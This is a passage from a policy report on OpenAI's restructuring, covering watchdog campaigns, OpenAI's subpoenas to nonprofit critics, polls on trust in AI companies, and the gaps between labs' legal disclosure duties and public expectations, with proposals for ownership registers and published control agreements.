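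The letter also prompted a former employee to respond. OpenAI's lawyers denied that employees had supported Altman's return in 2023 for financial reasons. The former employee, who had signed the staff letter supporting him, told Obsolete that a tender offer (a chance to sell shares to investors) had been under way and that people had "millions of dollars on the line". The source was anonymous and couldn't speak for hundreds of colleagues, but the claim was specific enough for others to check.

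### The OpenAI Files

In June 2025, The Midas Project and another watchdog group, the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, an online collection of documents and reported concerns. It covered the restructuring, Altman's integrity, the company's safety practices and its leaders' conflicts of interest.

Most of the material was already public but scattered across court papers, old announcements and years of press coverage. The collection let readers compare, for example, what OpenAI had promised about capped profits with what it later proposed. It also gave reporters and officials a convenient place to start.

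It opposed the restructuring and set out to document concerns, so its selection of evidence was bound to favor the case against OpenAI. The same caution applies to the later *OpenAI Report Card*. Either can serve as a guide to the original documents, but its conclusions call for more care.

### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

OpenAI had already linked the petitioners to Musk in its May letter, writing that their positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors". Aguilar complained that the company was implying his coalition worked with Musk and, at the same time, emailing coalition members to propose a partnership. Not For Private Gain told Obsolete that it had received no funding from OpenAI's competitors.

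Later in 2025, OpenAI used Musk's lawsuit to investigate such links by sending subpoenas to groups that were not parties to the case. NBC News counted at least seven nonprofit recipients, including Encode, The Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the demands as a normal part of the lawsuit. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring, and other groups had started campaigning against OpenAI. Kwon said this raised questions about who was funding the groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk.

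Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena for his private messages with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. He denied that Musk funded Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics while Encode was supporting SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for records of the group's contacts with journalists, congressional offices and former employees about the restructuring.

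OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk's money, because he had given $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, another of the recipients. But OpenAI could have limited its requests to each group's payments from Musk or his companies and its communications with him or them. Its demands for information about contacts with reporters and former employees went much further.

A former employee who had quietly helped one of these groups would have good reason to stop if OpenAI might obtain the messages. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not "seem great". Even if OpenAI never punished anyone it identified, such broad demands could discourage the people best able to explain a restructuring from doing so.

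### When reporting came before an official step

Reporting by The Washington Post prompted Grassley's letter to OpenAI of 1 August 2024. On 12 July the Post had reported that OpenAI rushed safety tests on a new model to meet its launch date, and the next day it reported the SEC complaint. Grassley cited both articles and asked OpenAI for its revised employee agreements by 15 August. Five other senators, led by Brian Schatz, also asked about employee agreements after the Post's reports, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*.

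The articles clearly influenced the inquiry, but the whistleblowers had also contacted Grassley's office directly. He wrote on the letterhead of a committee on which he was the senior minority-party member, so he could ask OpenAI for answers but could not compel them on his own.

Reporters also revealed OpenAI's restructuring plan before the company did. On 6 December 2024, three weeks before OpenAI published its plan, one of Bonta's deputies wrote to the company to ask about what The Markup called a "reported" plan to become a for-profit corporation. He reminded OpenAI that its articles of incorporation made its assets "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose". Bonta said his investigation had begun months earlier, so press reports probably didn't prompt it, but they gave his office a specific plan to ask about.

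### Campaign pressure and the reversal of May 2025

When OpenAI announced on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, credited both "civic leaders" and talks with the two attorneys general, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*. The timing is consistent with the campaign having influenced the decision. The coalition filed its petition on 9 April, the former employees submitted their brief two days later, and Not For Private Gain published its open letter later that month.

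But both official reviews had been going on for months, and a federal judge had taken Musk's charity claim seriously in March. The timing cannot show which of these mattered most.

The attorneys general's power to sue is better evidence, since the campaigners could not sue. The petition and the April open letter were addressed to attorneys general, so campaign pressure probably worked largely through them, if it worked at all. Public support may have made it politically easier for the two officials to be firm with a powerful company.

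Not For Private Gain and the former employees wanted the nonprofit to keep control, which it did in a weaker form. The petitioners wanted its assets moved to independent charities, but that didn't happen. This suggests that the campaigners had most influence where their demands matched what the officials were already seeking.

In May, Not For Private Gain proposed that the new company's certificate of incorporation include a duty to put the mission before profit. The attorneys general secured such a rule for safety and security in the October terms. They may have taken the idea from the campaigners, or they or their lawyers may have thought of it themselves.

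It is unclear whom Taylor meant by civic leaders. He may have meant the petitioners or the commission of civic leaders that OpenAI itself had appointed in April. One commission member, Robert Ross, had run The California Endowment, whose current chief executive signed the petition. OpenAI had reason to credit civic leaders publicly, since this made the decision look like a response to advice rather than a concession to regulators.

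The reversal may also have required less pressure than it seemed to. SoftBank, a large investor, said after the announcement that "nothing has really changed" from its point of view, according to Obsolete. If other investors agreed, OpenAI could keep the nonprofit in control without giving up much of the money it wanted.

Regulatory pressure is therefore more likely to be the direct cause, though the campaigns plausibly strengthened it and may have shaped some of the later terms. How much they added is guesswork. The attorneys general's correspondence with OpenAI from early 2025 and the minutes of its board meetings would help show this, but neither is public.

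## Where legal duties fall short of public expectations

Campaigners who press labs for information usually say they act for the public. Polls support that claim on safety, but pollsters have asked very little about who owns or controls the labs.

### Opinion polls on AI companies

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) polled 1,690 American adults online on 18 and 19 June, and 89% supported requiring AI companies to publish the safety-test results of their most powerful systems. The same share wanted independent evaluators to review those systems before release.

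Those figures are probably somewhat high, because respondents could only support or oppose each idea. When Verasight asked who should have the final say in safety disputes, 49% chose the government, 15% the companies, and 35% "I'm not sure". Even if a third of people have no firm view on publishing test results, supporters would probably outnumber opponents by a wide margin.

Few people trust AI companies to manage without supervision. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that 73% of the 1,277 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on 20 September, worried AI companies had not gone far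 enough to prevent serious harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported similar doubts in a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September.

The Hugging Face attack in July may have made people warier than usual. But when CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults in May, large majorities already believed that gaining power was a main reason AI companies encouraged people to use AI.

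Most Americans also think the government has done too little to regulate AI. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center from 16 June to 19 July, 68% held this view, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. In the center's previous survey, in February and March, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15% preferred the states, but so far the states have handled most of the oversight of OpenAI's restructuring.

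These polls are easy to overinterpret. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier poll of 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March, found that 76% thought businesses were not "doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI". A respondent annoyed by a bank's chatbot could answer no without having any opinion on who should control OpenAI.

No published poll appears to have asked Americans what a lab should disclose when it restructures. Verasight came closest to the subject of ownership when it asked about a proposal to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund. Support was 64% among the half of respondents told that the proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders, and 69% among those told only that it came from "a Senator". Each half had about 850 people, so the five-point gap could be due to chance. The result suggests that many people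 want the public to own part of these companies, but it doesn't show whether they want the shareholder agreements disclosed.

A good poll on restructuring would be hard to write because many people don't know the companies. Caltech researchers found that 74% of their sample had heard of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic and 15% of xAI. A pollster would have to explain xAI's merger with SpaceX before asking about it, and the explanation would influence the answers. A simple principle would be easier to ask about, such as whether a charity that gives up part of a business should have to publish what it received in return.

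Two existing surveys could include such a question. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans through YouGov in November and December 2025 and plans to repeat the survey regularly, although a lab that pays for a survey also chooses what to ask. Just Capital (2026), which studies what the public expects of large companies, surveyed 1,000 adults on 18 August but could not calculate a margin of error because the sample was not random. It also collected the AI disclosures of 1,002 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, in nine areas.

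The polls are good evidence that people want independent checks and published safety results. It is reasonable to infer that people also want to know who controls the labs, because someone who doesn't trust a company's leaders has an obvious reason to ask who could replace them.

### Who must be told and what the public sees

The table lists seven kinds of information that matter in a restructuring. It includes OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware under "who must be told" because the states can enforce them.

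| Information | Who must be told | What the public sees at OpenAI | What the public sees at Anthropic | What the public sees at SpaceX, which owns xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership stakes | The SEC, when a company files to list; New York State from 2027 | Rounded figures from October 2025 | Holders of more than 5% of voting shares | Holders of more than 5% of voting shares |
| Power over directors | The state registrar; for OpenAI, also two attorneys general before a major change | The certificate and the agreements with the states | The certificate and the prospectus | The prospectus |
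| Valuation of transferred assets | An attorney general, if he or she investigates a transfer of charitable assets | Totals, without the workings | Audited accounts; no charitable assets to value | Audited accounts; the merger valuations, without the workings |
| Contracts with investors | The SEC, if they are material to a company that lists; competition officials in some mergers | A summary of Microsoft's terms | Material contracts, with some deletions | Material contracts, with some deletions |
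| Safety committee decisions | Nobody routinely; two attorneys general can ask OpenAI at regular meetings | What a trial witness revealed | What the company chooses to publish | What the company chooses to publish |
| Executives' conflicts of interest | The SEC, at a company that lists; the tax authority, for some dealings of a charity | Parts, from tax returns and a trial | Most deals above $120,000 | Most deals above $120,000 |
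| Changes of mission | The state registrar, if the certificate changes; for OpenAI, also two attorneys general 21 days ahead | The amended certificate, but not the advance notice | The amended certificate and a notice to investors | A change to the charter, but a mission outside it can change without notice |

More officials monitor OpenAI's structure than monitor the other two labs', yet OpenAI discloses less to the public about its owners, contracts and conflicts of interest. Charity law and the October 2025 agreements require it to give information to attorneys general, who mostly keep it private, whereas securities law requires public disclosure. The difference would shrink if OpenAI listed its shares.

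None of the three labs has to report its safety committee's decisions regularly. Of the seven items, such reporting is probably the closest to what people told pollsters they wanted. A published test result might show that a model can find weaknesses in hospital computers, but not whether a committee asked for a delay, whether management agreed, or what changed before the release. People who want test results published would presumably also want to know what the company did about a bad one.

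In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compares the structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and argues that all of them "ultimately move to the beat of the market" whatever their legal form. If so, the public would learn more from the companies' contracts, conflicts of interest and decisions than from their rules for appointing directors. The claim is a little too sweeping, because OpenAI's safety committee requested two delays, according to its chair. But nobody outside the company knows how much money those delays cost it, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI would give up much money for safety.

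The report also shows how critics can use a listing. It cites Anthropic's amended registration document, which reports an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Outsiders arguing that Anthropic was under financial pressure previously had to rely on leaks and estimates.

### Duties about models and duties about companies

New AI laws may not fill these gaps, because most of their disclosure duties concern models. They cover what a system can do, how the lab tested it and what has gone wrong. A lab could meet all of those duties while its owners, directors and legal purpose changed completely.

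California's SB 53 is a good example. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) traces the law to a vetoed bill on catastrophic harm from AI and to the expert group the governor then convened. The final act added sections to California's business, government and labor codes, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It did not change the Corporations Code, which contains the rules on nonprofits and their assets.

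Under SB 53, a large lab must publish a safety framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the same frameworks and reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Neither document has to describe a sale of shares or a change in who appoints the directors.

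SB 53 does require labs to disclose some governance changes. A lab's safety framework must describe the internal practices that ensure the lab follows it, and the lab must publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification. If a framework names a committee that can stop a release, and a restructuring takes that power away, the lab would have to publish the change and explain it. But the same restructuring might leave no public trace if the framework had never mentioned the committee. In early September 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still did not mention its committee's power to stop a release. California could fix this with a short amendment requiring each lab to name everyone who has that power.

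Illinois' SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. An auditor who looked at governance as well as testing could check whether a safety committee had enough staff and received the information it needed. What the public would learn depends on how much of the audit the lab has to publish.

The EU's AI Act gives officials broader access to information. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand a provider's technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. It can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Labs that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also commit to assigning responsibility for serious risks at every level of the organization and providing enough resources to manage them. A European official could therefore reasonably ask a signatory who staffs its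 safety committee. But the Commission has to protect trade secrets, and its questions must relate to compliance with the act, so it probably could not demand the valuation of an American charity's shares.

### New York's ownership filings

One section of the RAISE Act is plainly about the company. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. A privately held lab must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years.

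A statement filed by OpenAI in January 2027 would cover owners back to January 2022, well before the recapitalization. It should name the OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft and any other large holder, and might show who fell below 5% during that period. However, the act requires only a list of owners, not the size of each stake or any special right to appoint directors. New York could learn that the Foundation owns at least 5% of OpenAI but not whether it owns 26% or 20%, unless the state office that receives the statements asks for more on its form.

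A listed company has to name only those who own 50% or more. This makes sense to the extent that securities filings already identify holders above 5%, but it works less well for labs with unusual shares. At Anthropic, Founder LLC has 50.1% of the general votes but no claim on profits, and it is unclear whether that counts as a 50% interest. xAI would presumably have to name SpaceX, its parent, but might not have to name Elon Musk.

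The public may not see any of these names. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details, but the law doesn't specify whether the list must include their owners. The wording suggests, but doesn't establish, that legislators may have expected the office to publish the rest of each statement, because a list of company names would contain no contact details to leave out. The office could settle the question before the first statements arrive by using the rulemaking section of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

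A lab must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership or the information in the statement materially changes. The ownership condition is valuable because it could reveal a transfer of the technology even if nobody sold any shares. But the lab would probably file after the transfer, which wouldn't give anyone time to object. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The ban on operating in New York without a current statement is a much stronger reason to comply, if the state is willing to enforce it.

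### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, signed an accord at the White House. NDTV Profit reported that it was voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump described it as "morally binding". The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

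These subjects are closer to corporate governance than most of what SB 53 requires. They could matter most at xAI, which has no charity regulator and no legal duty to a public mission. But a board committee at SpaceX would consist of directors whom Musk can replace, and an auditor's findings help the public only if the company releases them. Signing the accord also carried little legal risk for the companies, because nobody can sue them for ignoring it.

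A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences once a company repeats it to customers. If the company advertises a safeguard that doesn't exist, it may break consumer protection law, and officials can investigate without relying on the accord.

### Consumer protection as a way to obtain documents

Consumer protection law covers any lab that deals with the public, whether or not it has ever been a charity. Officials who suspect unfair or deceptive practices can demand documents before deciding whether to sue. The company can ask a court to narrow the demand, but it can't refuse just because it is privately owned.

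Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that a coalition of 42 state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI in June 2026. New York's attorney general served a subpoena for documents on advertising, how OpenAI keeps users engaged, consumer and health data, the treatment of minors and older people, the company's models, and internal policies. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

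The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law nationally, followed on 14 October by serving OpenAI and Anthropic with civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards as part of a wider investigation into whether leading AI companies were putting consumers at risk.

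The reported subjects do not include ownership or the transfer of assets, but investigators could still examine governance indirectly. For example, a lab might advertise that an independent committee approves every release, while officials suspect that the committee rarely meets. The committee's minutes, its members' other jobs and the contract defining its powers would all help show whether the advertisement was true. Officials would find it harder to demand an old valuation of the nonprofit's shares, because few customers relied on it when choosing ChatGPT.

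This approach has the same weakness as the attorneys general's review of OpenAI. Investigators normally keep what they collect confidential, and if they close the case, the public may learn nothing. The public learns more from a lawsuit or settlement. When the FTC settles a case by consent order, it normally publishes the proposed terms with an explanation and takes public comments for 30 days before finalizing the order. California and Delaware published their agreements with OpenAI only after the parties had settled the terms, so the public had no comparable chance to find problems.

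### What became of AB 501

California briefly considered a much stricter approach. In March 2025, Assemblymember Diane Papan introduced AB 501, which would have stopped OpenAI's conversion, though it didn't name the company. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025), the bill covered "startup venture capital nonprofits" with combined revenue of at least $100 million in any five-year period. It would have barred them from converting into several other kinds of corporation, including public benefit corporations, and from selling assets with a total market value above $100 million.

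The proposal lasted less than two weeks. On 3 April Papan removed all of it and turned AB 501 into a bill about liens on aircraft, as Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025) reported. She did not announce the change. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* noted that OpenAI had for the first time hired lobbyists to oppose bills in Sacramento. The hiring doesn't show that lobbying changed Papan's mind, and her reasons remain unclear.

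The one good idea in AB 501 was to cover large transfers of assets as well as formal conversions, so OpenAI could not have avoided the whole bill by arguing that its nonprofit had not converted. But a ban was a crude remedy, because it would have blocked sales at generous prices as well as poor ones and might have encouraged future founders to start their nonprofits in another state. A bill that used the same $100 million threshold to require publication would have been easier to defend and would still have given the public most of the information it lacked in 2025.

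### Proposals for more disclosure

Legislation could require a public hearing and a published valuation before a large charity gives up control of a business or a major share of its profits. California already holds public meetings when nonprofits sell health facilities. For other charities, the attorney general would publish the proposed terms and the advisers' report, hear objections, and give written reasons for a decision. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025) asked for a full accounting of OpenAI's charitable assets. This procedure would provide such an accounting before every large transfer, without requiring a petition.

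The objections are that hearings take time and that forecasts are valuable to competitors. OpenAI's investors had made their funding conditional on quick changes, and a long hearing could have become a general argument about AI with little discussion of the price. A fixed period of perhaps 60 days would limit the delay. The advisers could publish a range of values and their main assumptions, such as the probability of extremely large profits, without releasing the company's detailed forecasts.

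A public ownership register would be cheaper, and New York could create most of one by publishing the statements it will already receive. The main objection is privacy. In 2022 the EU's top court struck down a rule that opened company ownership registers to the general public, because it interfered too much with owners' private lives. That concern is serious for the owner of a small family business, who may fear fraud or kidnapping, but much weaker for a register limited to holders of more than 5% of a few frontier labs, since most of these holders are probably companies, funds or well-known founders.

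A register that lists only shareholdings could also mislead, because control at OpenAI and Anthropic isn't proportional to the size of a holding. The register should therefore include each holder's voting rights and any power to appoint or remove directors.

Lawmakers could also require labs to publish their control agreements, meaning the contracts and trust documents that determine who can overrule whom. At OpenAI, these include the contract that gives the safety committee its power over releases. A company might object that such documents contain commercial secrets or reveal security procedures that would help an attacker. The rule SB 53 already applies to safety frameworks would be a reasonable way to handle this for control agreements too. It lets a lab black out sensitive passages, but the lab must keep the full version for five years and, where it safely can, describe what kind of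 information it removed and why.

Companies may respond to disclosure requirements by writing vaguer contracts and settling the details in conversation. A regulator could partly prevent this by refusing to recognize any safeguard that a lab has not put in writing. For example, OpenAI would have to publish the text that creates its committee's veto before the regulator would count it as a safeguard.

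The most controversial proposal is to widen standing so that people other than the attorney general and a charity's insiders can sue over charitable assets. The evidence that came out of Musk's lawsuit supports the idea, but opponents reasonably fear that charities would spend donated money on continual litigation.

A narrower right could meet much of that concern. A legislature could let any resident ask a judge to order the publication of a document that the law already requires a charity or lab to disclose, without letting that person seek damages or undo a deal. Public records laws work roughly this way, since people who request a government document usually don't have to show a special stake in it. But the right would do little good on its own. A judge could not order OpenAI to publish its 2025 valuation, for example, until another law required charities to publish their valuations.
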